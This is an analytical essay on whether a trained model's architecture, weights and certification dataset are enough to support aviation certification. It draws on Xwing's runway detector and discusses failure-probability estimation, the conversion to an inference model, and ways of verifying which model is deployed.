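# Whether a Model's Architecture, Weights and Certification Dataset Can Substantiate Its Certification

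## What a certificate for a trained model claims

In their literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) define certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. In aviation the third party is a government regulator, and the product may be a whole aircraft or one piece of its equipment. Machine learning makes certification harder because a trained model gets its behaviour from examples, while much of the evidence regulators ask for depends on programmers having written the behaviour line by line. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) proposed that a developer need only trace the finished model and the dataset on which a separate team judges it. How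 good that proposal is depends on what the certificate is taken to claim.

### Applicant, authority and requirement

Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company seeking approval for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their worked example is a runway detector, a model that locates the four corners of the runway in a camera image taken during the landing approach. Software without machine learning then calculates the aircraft's position from those corners and checks that the result is plausible.

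Xwing is the applicant, the organisation that asks for approval. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States; its European counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). American regulations require the applicant to show that it complies with every applicable requirement. The applicant must also tell the FAA how it showed compliance, as the agency explains in a notice on the procedure. The FAA then examines the material and decides whether it agrees. A certification claim is therefore one that the applicant supports with evidence and the authority accepts.

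The requirements themselves are fairly abstract. The central one for large aeroplanes is that the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it has to be. The way an applicant shows this, called the "means of compliance", is separate from the requirement. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable means and leaves applicants free to propose others. Industry committees write the detailed standards, such as DO-178C for airborne software, and authorities recognise them as acceptable.

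Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and grade the consequences. The grade sets the maximum rate at which the failure may occur and the development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development work must be.

| Level | Failure would be | Effect | Usual ceiling, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |
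| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required |
| E | Without safety effect | Inconvenience | None |

Durand and colleagues grade a missed runway as major, hence level C, but their ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is per approach, while the table's is per flight hour. The FAA divides the chance of failure during a typical flight by the flight's length in hours, so with one approach per flight the two ceilings agree only if the flight lasts ten hours. On a one-hour flight, Durand and colleagues' ceiling is ten times looser. The difference matters little here, because they call their hazard analysis notional and the FAA wrote its table for a larger class of aeroplane than the Caravan,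 but it shows that a failure probability means little without its unit.

The ceiling concerns failures, when a part stops working as intended, while the level concerns errors, the mistakes people make in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA defines development assurance as the planned, systematic work of finding and correcting these errors. In the same circular, the agency warns that meeting the numerical guidelines provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

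### How a model comes about

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations, including which layers it has, their order and how they connect. Xwing adapted a published design for locating objects and their key points in images. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as how many images the training program handles at a time (four, in this case). The training program sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the architecture, often millions of them. It runs labelled images through the model, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Xwing allowed up to 90,000 rounds of this, starting from weights that others had already trained on large public image collections. Architecture, hyperparameters and weights together are the instantiating artifacts, because anyone who has them can rebuild the trained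 model without training it again.

Developers split their data by use. Xwing's training data, which set the weights, were 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 rendered ones. The developers compared versions of the model on validation data, 4,067 images from another 10 flights, and kept the version from about round 50,000, which scored best. Choosing a version by its validation score makes that score slightly overstate the model's performance. The certification dataset, 3,488 images from 9 flights, is supposed to avoid this bias. Durand and colleagues would have a certification team keep it from the developers, run the model on it, and return only the results. No landing sequence may contribute images to both the training and the certification data.

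After training, the weights stay fixed. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses the term "learned" AI for such a system and "learning" AI for one that keeps changing in operation and so has no single version to approve. Durand and colleagues consider only learned AI, as does *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group drawn largely from French aerospace, rail and car companies. Before flight, engineers convert the trained model into an executable version for the aircraft's computer, called the inference model, and the conversion can alter the model slightly.

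### Why nobody can trace a requirement to a weight

DO-178C calls for traceability in both directions. If a system is required to warn the crew below 500 feet, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, the tests that run it at 499 and 501, and the results. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, which lets reviewers catch code that does something nobody asked for.

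Durand and colleagues give several reasons why one cannot find the weights that implement a requirement such as finding the runway. There are too many weights, and each one's role varies with the image. Engineers did not derive them from physics or from a requirement, as they would the constants in a conventional controller. The model's intermediate results do not, in general, correspond to anything a person could name. Anyone can change one weight, rerun the model and measure the difference, so Durand and colleagues' conclusion that one cannot trace the effect of a single parameter on the output is too strong if taken literally. But there is no requirement to compare that difference with.

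The FAA places the break at the same point. A conventional designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and justifies each step, but a learned model has no detailed requirements between "find the runway" and its weights. Tracing a weight back to its origin leads to the training data because, according to Delseny and colleagues, data determine the behaviour of a learned component much as instructions determine that of a classical one.

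Code coverage also stops being a useful measure of testing for a neural network. For ordinary software, engineers measure what share of the code their tests have exercised, and a gap reveals either a missing test or unneeded code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give a neural network 100% coverage, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. (Durand and colleagues write that different inputs activate different subsets of parameters. Both can be right, because the program does the same arithmetic on every image, but how much each intermediate result contributes varies from image to image.) One photograph of one runway on a clear day would give full coverage and leave fog, dusk and every other runway untested.

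### Three claims that run together

The requirement applies only to the model as a whole, so the evidence must concern the behaviour of the whole model. People make at least three different claims about that behaviour in nearly the same words.

One claim is that the model achieved a particular score on a particular dataset. For example, Xwing's detector reached an average precision of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for the corners on its validation data. Average precision is a standard measure of how well predicted objects match labelled ones. Anyone with the executable model, the images, the labels and the scoring rule can check such a claim by rerunning the evaluation, but the claim covers only those images.

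Another claim is that the model will perform to a stated level in its operational design domain, the listed conditions in which it is meant to work and their expected proportions. If p(x) is the share of uses that take place under conditions x, and fail(x) is 1 when the model fails there and 0 when it does not, then the failure probability is the sum of p(x) · fail(x) over all the conditions, or an integral where they vary continuously. Durand and colleagues simplify their example so that only two conditions vary. The glide angle clusters around 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway runs from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more common. About 18% of cases then lie beyond 2 miles. A hypothetical detector that never misses within 2 miles and misses one time in thirty beyond that has a failure probability of 0.18 × 1/30, or about 0.006. For an operator with half its cases beyond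 2 miles, the same detector, with the same weights, has a failure probability of about 0.017.

Durand and colleagues ran a deliberately shortened trial of their estimation method, which put the detector's failure probability at 0.0058, 58 times the ceiling. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within 2 miles of the runway. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it would make the claim true by changing the domain. The failure probability is also per image, since one angle and one distance determine a single image, while an approach produces a stream of them.

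This claim extends beyond the available data, so it is an inference, and a high score can mislead. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* gives the examples of rare weather, unusual equipment faults and incomplete sensor readings. A model that fails in all of these cases can still score high if the test set contains few or none of them.

The remaining claim is that the output is stable under small changes to the input. For an image x and a margin ε, this means that every image x′ within distance ε of x gets the same output as x or, for a detector that returns coordinates, an output within some tolerance. A mathematical guarantee of this kind is called a robustness certificate, which is distinct from the certificate an authority issues. Delseny and colleagues call the property local robustness and distinguish it from global robustness, the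 ability to keep doing the job when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Durand and colleagues think an attack on the images at an airport is unlikely, but small variations also occur in ordinary operation.

A model can have either stability or accuracy without the other. A detector that reports "no runway" for every image is perfectly stable but useless. Conversely, a model may score well on a set of photographs and still change its answer when somebody alters a few pixels in one of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe meetings with industry in which the FAA listed the engineering characteristics it wants applicants to write requirements for. The list includes the three claims under separate names. "Precision" is agreement with the data used in modelling (not the narrower machine-learning sense), "expected error" is the statistical error when the model makes predictions, and "sensitivity"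 is the change in output when the input changes.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

An applicant can support a claim with product evidence, which comes from examining or testing the finished model, or with process evidence, which shows how the model was developed. Product evidence includes scores, estimated failure probabilities and robustness certificates. Process evidence includes records of where the training data came from, who checked the labels, which versions the developers tried and how they handled mistakes. Delseny and colleagues write that most current certification standards rely on process. They see growing interest in certifying by demonstrated properties instead, but no agreement on which set of properties would be complete.

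The FAA notes in its circular that engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly, and it still considers this suitable for simple systems. Where a system has too many states to test them all, the applicant may rely on a disciplined development process instead. A model that takes camera images is clearly a complex system, since nobody can test every image. But the usual development process for complex software cannot be applied either, because it depends on tracing requirements into code, and learned weights do not permit that.

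Regulators have begun to look for replacements. EASA's is learning assurance, planned work to show that developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Its rules are unfinished. EASA has published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in September 2026 it was moving towards requirements for particular domains, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA has leaned towards evaluating the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report its concern that a forthcoming joint industry standard emphasises development processes and gives too little weight to that evaluation.

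Practice so far is mixed. The FAA has approved a means of compliance for a small neural network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function partly because its risk is low, since it is level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. The company's submission covered the network's design, operating conditions and test results, as well as the training data and procedure, which Durand and colleagues do not think are strictly necessary. They treat training records as good internal practice that may matter less to an authority, so in their view a certificate would rest almost entirely on product evidence. That leaves open which of the three claims the finished model and its certification dataset can support by themselves.

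## The argument that two artifacts are enough

Durand, Dubois and Moss wrote their paper while Xwing was applying for approval. FlightGlobal reported that the company submitted a plan to the FAA in April 2023 for certifying uncrewed cargo flights. According to Joby, the air-taxi maker that bought Xwing's autonomy division in 2024, no other company had yet received an official FAA project for certifying a large uncrewed aircraft. Durand and colleagues wrote that their work was already supplementing Xwing's certification process, but they report no verdict from the FAA. The paper is therefore an applicant's argument about what evidence applicants should have to provide.

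Durand and colleagues make the claim about two artifacts in a single paragraph, after listing everything a developer should record so that someone else could repeat a training run: the data and labels, the model itself, the training hardware and software, the starting weights, the random seeds, and the logs. From this list they pick the instantiating artifacts, add the certification dataset, and argue that the two "alone are sufficient" for an evaluator to rebuild the model and check that it meets its performance and robustness requirements.

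### The steps of the argument

They do not number their steps, and some of the reasoning stands elsewhere in the paper. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. The model is fixed. Its weights no longer change, and it always gives the same output for the same input.
2. The instantiating artifacts are enough to rebuild that model.
3. An evaluator can judge the rebuilt model as a black box, from its inputs and outputs alone, on data that represent the operational design domain.
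4. Developers could make many different models from the same training and validation data, so those data do not settle which model the authority is certifying.
5. Records of the training data and of the rest of development are therefore good internal practice, but they "might not be as critical for certification substantiation".

Much of the argument depends on the weights being fixed. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, an earlier Xwing proposal by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), lists what determines a model's output: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the model in flight, and the input image. Once an evaluator has the finished weights, the first three are no longer needed to determine the output, because they affect it only through those weights. Gariel and colleagues still wanted developers to track them, so that anyone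 could retrain the model and get an identical file. Durand and colleagues build on that framework and recommend the same tracking, but they no longer make the certificate depend on it.

Durand and colleagues treat the model as a black box for mostly practical reasons. Architectures change quickly, and applicants customise even the well-known ones, so an authority could not approve them one by one. Allowing only interpretable models would reduce performance, and with it some of the safety that machine learning might bring. Programs that prove properties of a network from its weights were too slow in 2023 for the networks that aerospace companies use. Durand and colleagues also think an evaluator who measures the whole system's performance does not need to understand the layers inside.

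This choice changes what the first artifact is for. A strict black-box evaluator needs only an executable that accepts images and returns corners, and would never look at a weight. In the paper, the traced weights serve to identify the model: they let the applicant show that the executable on the aircraft's computer corresponds to the model that came out of development. (Some hyperparameters do not help even with that. The learning rate, which sets how far each training round moves the weights, matters only to someone who wants to train again.)

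The condition that the data represent the operational design domain matters more than its place in the list suggests. Gariel and colleagues set the goal that acceptable performance on the certification dataset should imply acceptable performance in operation. To reach that goal, Durand and colleagues want the list of operating conditions to be complete and correct, and the dataset to span the full range of each condition. They also want it to include rare cases, weighted by how often they occur. They propose statistical indicators, some from FAA research, for checking the coverage. The second artifact is therefore of little use without a description of the domain and evidence that the images match it.

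Durand and colleagues conclude too much from the point that the same data can produce many models. Training data do not identify a model, but they can still be evidence about it. An evaluator who knew that the training images included no snow-covered runways would know to test those first. The paper leaves room for such evidence, since it asks applicants to trace "at least" the two artifacts and calls the other records only less critical. Few people would dispute the proposal as a minimum. But the paper also makes the much stronger claim that the two artifacts "alone are sufficient", which would spare an applicant from opening its training records to an authority. Durand and colleagues support this claim with a comparison to hardware certification, which Durand offered more tentatively, as a possible inspiration, in *Ready for takeoff*, a talk from the same year.

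### What stays conventional

The two artifacts are meant to cover only the learned component. For the rest of the aircraft, Durand and colleagues keep the usual hazard analysis. Their notional table classes an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic and limits its probability to 1 in a billion per approach, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an undetected runway. After the hazard analysis, they write, it remains to follow a software process suited to the assurance level and to compute the learned component's failure probability over the operational design domain.

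Engineers would follow the existing standards, developing the software that runs the inference model under DO-178C and the computer it runs on under DO-254. They would test how fast the software runs, whether it makes execution errors and whether it gives the same output each time. These standards do not apply to the training code because it never runs in flight.

Conventional software also surrounds the detector. A health monitor checks whether the detector's confidence is high enough, whether this is the expected runway, whether the corners form a plausible shape, and whether the computed position has jumped. Other parts of the aircraft compare the result with the radio landing aid and with satellite and inertial navigation. The detector never moves the controls.

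The monitoring matters because the failure estimate counts only missed runways. A detector that reports a runway but puts its corners in the wrong place counts as a success. Wrong corners could make the computed position wrong, and the notional table classifies an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a ceiling a thousand times stricter than for a missed runway. The health monitor and the comparisons with other instruments have to catch that error. Testing the two artifacts as the paper describes would not measure how often it occurs.

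### Bayesian safety validation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw conditions at random from the operational design domain, run the detector in each, and count the misses, but nearly all the runs would be wasted on conditions where the detector succeeds. If the true probability were 0.0058, 999 runs would produce about six misses, and at the permitted 0.0001 they would probably produce none. A regular grid of conditions covers the domain more evenly, but as Durand explained in his talk, each new dimension multiplies the number of points and widens the gaps between them, until a failure can easily fall between two samples.

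*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss et al., 2023) describes a method that chooses each run based on the results of earlier runs. Xwing funded the work. The method needs a simulator that can produce any condition x and an operational model p(x) that gives the likelihood of each condition. For the runway detector, the flight simulator X-Plane renders an image at a given glide angle and distance. The detector processes the image, and the program records 1 if it misses the runway and 0 if it detects it.

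The program fits a surrogate to these results, a statistical model that approximates the detector and takes little compute to run. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x) for every condition x. The uncertainty is small near conditions the program has already tried and grows with distance from them.

In each round the program picks three new conditions. The first is the point where σ̂(x) is largest, which keeps the search from ignoring parts of the domain. The second lies near the predicted boundary between success and failure and maximises (f̂(x)·(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x)) · p(x)^(1/t), where t is the round number and λ sets the weight given to uncertainty. The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest where the prediction is halfway between success and failure. The exponent 1/t makes the operational model matter a great deal in early rounds and hardly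 at all in late ones, so the program locates the boundary first where flights are common and later everywhere. The program draws the third condition at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, or could given its uncertainty, and favours likely conditions. It then runs the detector on all three, refits the surrogate and starts the next round.

After the last round the detector plays no further part. The program lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the domain and reads the surrogate's prediction at each. The estimate is the operational weight of the points with a predicted failure, divided by the weight of all the points:

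P = Σ p(xᵢ)·[f̂(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5] / Σ p(xᵢ)

where the bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it does not.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with known answers. With all three ways of choosing points combined, the estimate came within 3.6% of the true failure probability. The error rose to about 25% without the search for uncertain points, and to 94% with boundary points alone. Uncertain points alone gave an error of 4.4%, but only 4% of those runs found a failure, against 30% for the full method. This matters because developers want examples of failures to learn from.

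The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, and the two trials that estimated it assumed different operating conditions. Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, found 571 failures in 999 runs, and estimated a failure probability of 0.0058. The shortened trial by Durand and colleagues gave the same estimate after 33 rounds, or 99 runs.

| | Longer trial | Shortened trial |
|---|---|---|
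| Rounds | 333 | 33 |
| Runs of the detector | 999 | 99 |
| Glide angle: standard deviation around 3 degrees | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Distance: standard deviation, before the cut-off at 4 nautical miles | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of cases beyond 2 nautical miles | About 5% | About 18% |
| Estimated failure probability | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |

Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the operational model, so the agreement is odd. It may be a coincidence, since more long distances should raise the estimate, fewer unusual angles could lower it, and the detector may have changed between the trials. Durand and colleagues do not explain the agreement. In the longer trial the estimate settled only after a little over 400 runs, so a figure from 99 runs is best read as an illustration of the procedure, not a measurement of the detector.

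The other difficulty is that the final sum counts the surrogate's predictions, not the detector's results, and a longer run would not change this. Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, point out that such an estimate inherits the surrogate's errors. In their example, a surrogate fitted to 50 points followed a wavy test function fairly well but still misclassified some conditions near the boundary. They propose saving part of the budget for real runs at the sampled conditions where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain.

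At a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, small errors of this kind can decide the outcome. Suppose the detector missed every runway beyond a cutoff distance and none nearer. Under the shortened trial's assumptions, an estimate of 0.0058 would put that cutoff at about 3.7 nautical miles. Moving the cutoff by one step on the grid that Moss and colleagues used, about 15 metres, would change the estimate by about 0.0002, twice the permitted failure probability.

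Durand and colleagues suggest switching the detector on only within 2 miles, which would help here because the boundary would then lie outside the domain. A separate pocket of failures could still exist closer in. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that an older surrogate method can miss isolated failure regions because nothing in it guarantees exploration. Bayesian safety validation uses one run in every three to explore, which is probably adequate for two dimensions and a few hundred rounds. But the real domain also includes roll angle, elevation, location, time of day and weather. A grid with 500 points along each of six dimensions would have more than 15 quadrillion points, and Moss and colleagues accept that their grid may not scale and that larger problems will need a better sampling scheme.

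### Where the example departs from the thesis

The worked example makes little use of the certification dataset, though it ought to rest on both artifacts if they were sufficient. Durand and colleagues describe how they assembled the dataset from 9 flights but do not report a score on it. (Their table gives a total of 65 flights for all the data, but its rows add up to 64.) The precision scores they do report, 0.89 and 0.99, come from the validation data, which had already guided the developers' choices. They also do not say how to convert an average precision into a chance of failure per approach, which is what the hazard analysis limits.

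The one number that they compare with the requirement, 0.0058, comes from the simulator. To check it, an authority would need the model, the simulator, the operational model and the surrogate's settings. It would not need the certification dataset, and most of what it would need is outside the two artifacts. Durand and colleagues say that applicants should validate any simulator through flight tests. Moss and colleagues propose doing this by flying a selection of the simulated conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results.

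The certification images might help test the simulator. Xwing stores the aircraft's position and attitude with each image, so an evaluator could render the same views in the simulator and see whether the detector succeeds and fails on the same ones. However, ordinary flights keep close to a 3-degree approach, so the comparison would include few of the unusual angles the simulator was meant to cover. The training data also included 5,000 rendered images. If the same or similar software rendered both the training and test images, the detector might do better in the simulator than in the air. An authority would need the training records to find out whether the software was the same or similar.

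The example offers even less evidence of robustness. The two artifacts are supposed to let an evaluator verify robustness, but the paper reports no test of how the output responds to small changes in an image. Bayesian safety validation varies the flight conditions, not individual pixels, and Durand said in his talk that Xwing was still working on robustness between the sampled points. The paper does report that the developers blurred and rotated training images and added artificial fog, rain and snow to make the detector more robust, but this is process evidence, which the thesis treats as less critical.

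The clearest conflict concerns the runways. Durand and colleagues recommend "healthy overfitting", which means training on every runway where the aircraft will operate. For Xwing, these were the runways at 65 airports, plus alternates for diversions, and they supplied 80% of the development data. This is sensible for a cargo airline, which flies known routes and does not need a detector that works everywhere. But the model is then expected to perform well at a given airport because it saw that airport in training. Nine flights would have to average more than seven landings each to cover 65 airports, so the certification images probably leave most of them out. An authority that wanted to know which airports the approval covers, or whether a newly added one needs new evidence, would have to look at the training data.

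The certification dataset also depends on records of development. Durand and colleagues call its traceability especially important and ask the applicant to validate that developers used none of its examples. That requires a record of what the development data contained, unless an evaluator collected the certification images after the developers had frozen the weights, in which case the dates alone would rule out overlap. The paper instead proposes that a certification team hold back part of each data-collection campaign and release the rest to the developers. The same flying programme then supplies both sets, and only the records can show which images went into which set.

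## Whether architecture and weights determine the system that is deployed

The two-artifact argument depends on the architecture and weights being enough to rebuild the model. Mathematically they are, because they define a function that, evaluated exactly, always gives the same runway corners for the same image. But computers only approximate that function, and the output that reaches the rest of the aircraft also depends on software and hardware that the artifacts do not include.

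### What else fixes the output

Before the detector runs, other software must convert the camera image to the size, colour order and range of values that the network expects. An error in that step would change every input but not the weights. After the network runs, Xwing's software discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.7. An engineer who rebuilt the network but set the cutoff at 0.6 would probably get a detector that misses fewer runways and reports more false ones. Durand and colleagues mention the cutoff only in passing, though it could be called a hyperparameter and so counted among the instantiating artifacts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the joint industry standard for aviation addresses this by treating the model and its input and output processing as one unit, the "machine learning constituent".

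A model's outputs can also depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, and to 1 if it adds the 1 last. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* that processors which do many calculations in parallel do not guarantee the order. The same program could then give slightly different outputs for the same image on two runs, contrary to the proposal's premise of a fixed model.

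### From the trained model to the inference model

Xwing trained its detector in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and converts it with a runtime library such as Nvidia's TensorRT. The conversion changes the detector in several ways.

Layer fusion merges consecutive calculations. For example, many image networks compute a weighted sum w·x + b, subtract a mean m and divide by a spread s. A converter can replace these steps with a single weighted sum that has weights w/s and offset (b − m)/s. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the executable now contains rounded numbers that are not in the traced weights. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. Geyer and colleagues at Airbus warn that the loss of performance from quantisation can be significant in some cases.

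The compiler then turns the calculations into processor instructions. Some processors keep intermediate results at extra precision while they are in registers, the processor's small internal memory. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves a result to main memory, the processor rounds it. The compiler may also use a combined instruction that computes x·y + z and rounds once instead of twice.

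Even with the same weights, image and number format, the order in which a processor rounds and adds can change whether the detector reports a runway. Suppose the last layer computes the confidence score from two intermediate results, 0.5625 and 0.4375, with weights 0.8125 and 0.625. The exact score is 0.457 + 0.273 = 0.730, which is above the 0.7 cutoff, so the detector reports a runway. Suppose the processor uses fixed-point arithmetic with four binary digits after the point, so it rounds every result to a multiple of 1/16. The weights and intermediate results are already multiples of 1/16, so storing them loses nothing. If the processor rounds each product and then adds, it gets 0.4375 + 0.25 = 0.6875, and the software discards the detection. If it adds first and rounds once, it gets 0.75, and the software keeps the detection.

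Real formats keep more digits, so only scores very close to the cutoff would flip. But a deep network rounds again in every layer. Geyer and colleagues tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the total error for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. The limit grew with depth until it was too large to be useful, and they measured the error on examples instead. Xwing's detector contains a 50-layer network of the same family, so a guaranteed limit would probably be no more useful there.

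How much of this an applicant must specify depends on how closely the inference model must match the trained one. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels of description, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations and how they connect | All of the arithmetic |
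| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for its format | The order of operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and those approximations | The use of extra-precise registers and combined instructions |
| SL3 | The processor resources for each operation, and the rounding rule | Nothing: the outputs agree bit for bit |

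A file with the architecture and weights reaches roughly SL1, since it stores the weights in a definite format. Anything beyond that has to be documented separately. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) proposed a notation for aeronautics that also records how engineers divide the calculations among processors.

### Measuring the inference model instead

Durand and colleagues accept that conversion may quantise the weights, but answer that the conversion is deterministic and that applicants compute the final certification metrics on the inference model. This is a good answer, because those metrics already include any effect of the rounding. In the worked example, the estimated failure probability came from the inference model, but the precision scores seem to come from the trained model, because the paper reports them before it describes the conversion.

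Whether architecture and weights determine the deployed system affects what the applicant has to deliver. The evaluator must run the tests on the aircraft's computer or on one that gives the same results, with the same image processing and the same cutoff. Where the test environment differs from the flight environment, Gariel and colleagues required evidence that the executable behaves identically in both. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check fidelity to the trained model on the combined software and hardware, because they cannot check it on either alone.

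Repeating every test on the aircraft's computer can be slow, so Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose that the applicant instead reserve part of the permitted error for the conversion. If a requirement allows corner errors of up to 5 pixels on the test images and the trained model's worst error is 4.2 pixels, the inference model passes as long as conversion moves no corner by more than 0.8 pixels on those images. For a yes-or-no output, the applicant counts as an error every image whose score the conversion could push across the cutoff. Valot and colleagues derive such margins for the usual metrics, and found that converted models in several industrial cases could keep the required properties even at reduced precision. The guarantee covers only the images on which the applicant compared the two models, and conversion might move a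 corner further on others.

Either way, the executable needs a traceable identity, together with its image processing, its settings and the computer it runs on. Durand and colleagues keep the conventional standards for the inference system, and those standards already control compilers and processors. Their framework as a whole can therefore determine the deployed system, but the two artifacts "alone" cannot.

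### Copying the file and repeating the training

An evaluator can show that they have the right model in two ways. The simpler is to copy the file and compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice different files never have the same hash. Xwing already uses hashes to detect changes in its image collection. If the evaluator's hash matches the applicant's, they have exactly the same weights, and the check takes seconds.

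The executable has a different hash from the trained weights, so comparing hashes can't show that one was converted from the other. If the converter is deterministic, an evaluator can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the deployed executable, but this requires the converter's exact version and settings, which are not among the instantiating artifacts.

The harder way is to train the model again and get an identical file. Gariel and colleagues maintain that a developer can do this "byte for byte" with a record of the training code and its dependencies, the random seeds, the starting weights and the datasets. In their own project they also recorded the graphics processors and drivers, and switched on the deterministic mode of their training software. But Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, write that identical code and data can give different weights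 on each run, and that retraining a large model would cost too much even if it worked. The two views are compatible because Gariel and colleagues trained a detector on 724 images under tight control, while Aguirre and Millet, writing for the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, were considering large models and outside auditors.

A matching hash identifies the file but doesn't show how the weights were trained, so it would match even if the developers had trained on the certification images. Retraining that reproduces the file ties the weights to particular data and code, because no other explanation of an identical file is credible. If the retrained file differs, the result is hard to interpret, since the applicant may have given a false record or merely updated a driver. Retraining also requires the training data, and it traces the weights back only to the starting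 weights. Those usually come from large companies with expensive computers, and Durand and colleagues say only that the same tracking would "in theory" make it possible to reproduce them.

### How an outsider can know which model is running

An evaluator who has identified the certified executable still needs to know that the aircraft uses it. Aguirre and Millet describe the risk that a provider deliberately has one model audited and then deploys another. In aviation, the more likely cause of a mismatch is an honest mistake, such as a maintenance crew loading last year's version.

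A signed hash is the cheapest protection. The authority, or the applicant under its supervision, computes the hash of the approved executable and signs it with a private key. Before each flight, the aircraft's computer hashes the file it has loaded and compares the result with the signed one. This catches damaged files and wrong versions. It does not catch a computer that someone has altered to report the approved hash and run something else. (Whether the computer itself matches its approved design is a matter of manufacturing conformity, which authorities check separately.)

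Hardware attestation moves that trust from the operator to the maker of the processor. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected region of memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program inside and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's version to produce signed statements about models. Its enclave program hashes the model and a test dataset as it reads them, so that nobody can swap a file between the hashing and the test. It then computes the model's accuracy and signs a statement that links the score to both hashes. A verifier checks the signature and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved programs. Other enclaves produce similar statements about a training run, the make-up of a training dataset or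 a single output.

Duddu and colleagues timed hashing and signing on six small networks, the largest with 14.7 million weights. These steps added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test and at most 0.32% to the time of a training run. Both figures are relative to the same work inside an enclave, so they leave out any slowdown from the enclave itself. The overhead was much higher for single outputs. One hardware signature takes 23 to 32 milliseconds, and the total overhead ranged from 39% to 3,955%, with the highest figure for a network that otherwise needed less than a millisecond. When the enclave instead signed with a software key that the hardware had attested once, the overhead fell to between 17% and 117%. (The paper prints these as 0.17% and 1.17%, but its timings, such as 0.88 milliseconds added to 0.75, show that they are ratios.) A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves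 33 milliseconds for each, so a hardware signature on every image would be impractical. One attestation when the computer starts would be enough to show which executable it loaded.

An attested score is reliable only if the enclave is secure and the dataset is suitable. Attackers have extracted signing keys from enclaves before, and Duddu and colleagues leave that problem to the manufacturers. Their system also relies on outside certifiers to confirm that a dataset suits its purpose. The signature shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular file of images, but those images might all show the same runway.

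Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. They let one party prove a statement to another without disclosing the private data behind it, so an applicant could prove a test score while keeping the model's weights secret. An early system for decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, proved the accuracy of one tree on 5,000 images in 250 seconds, according to *VeriLoRA* (2025).

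*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The auditor first chooses the measure and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the weights by sending a string that, like a hash, binds the developer to them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test data only after this commitment, so nobody can tune the weights to the test. The developer then runs the committed model on the data and proves that the score is correct. A runway detector's evaluator could follow the same order with freshly collected images. If the authority may see the weights, a dated hash would work almost as well.

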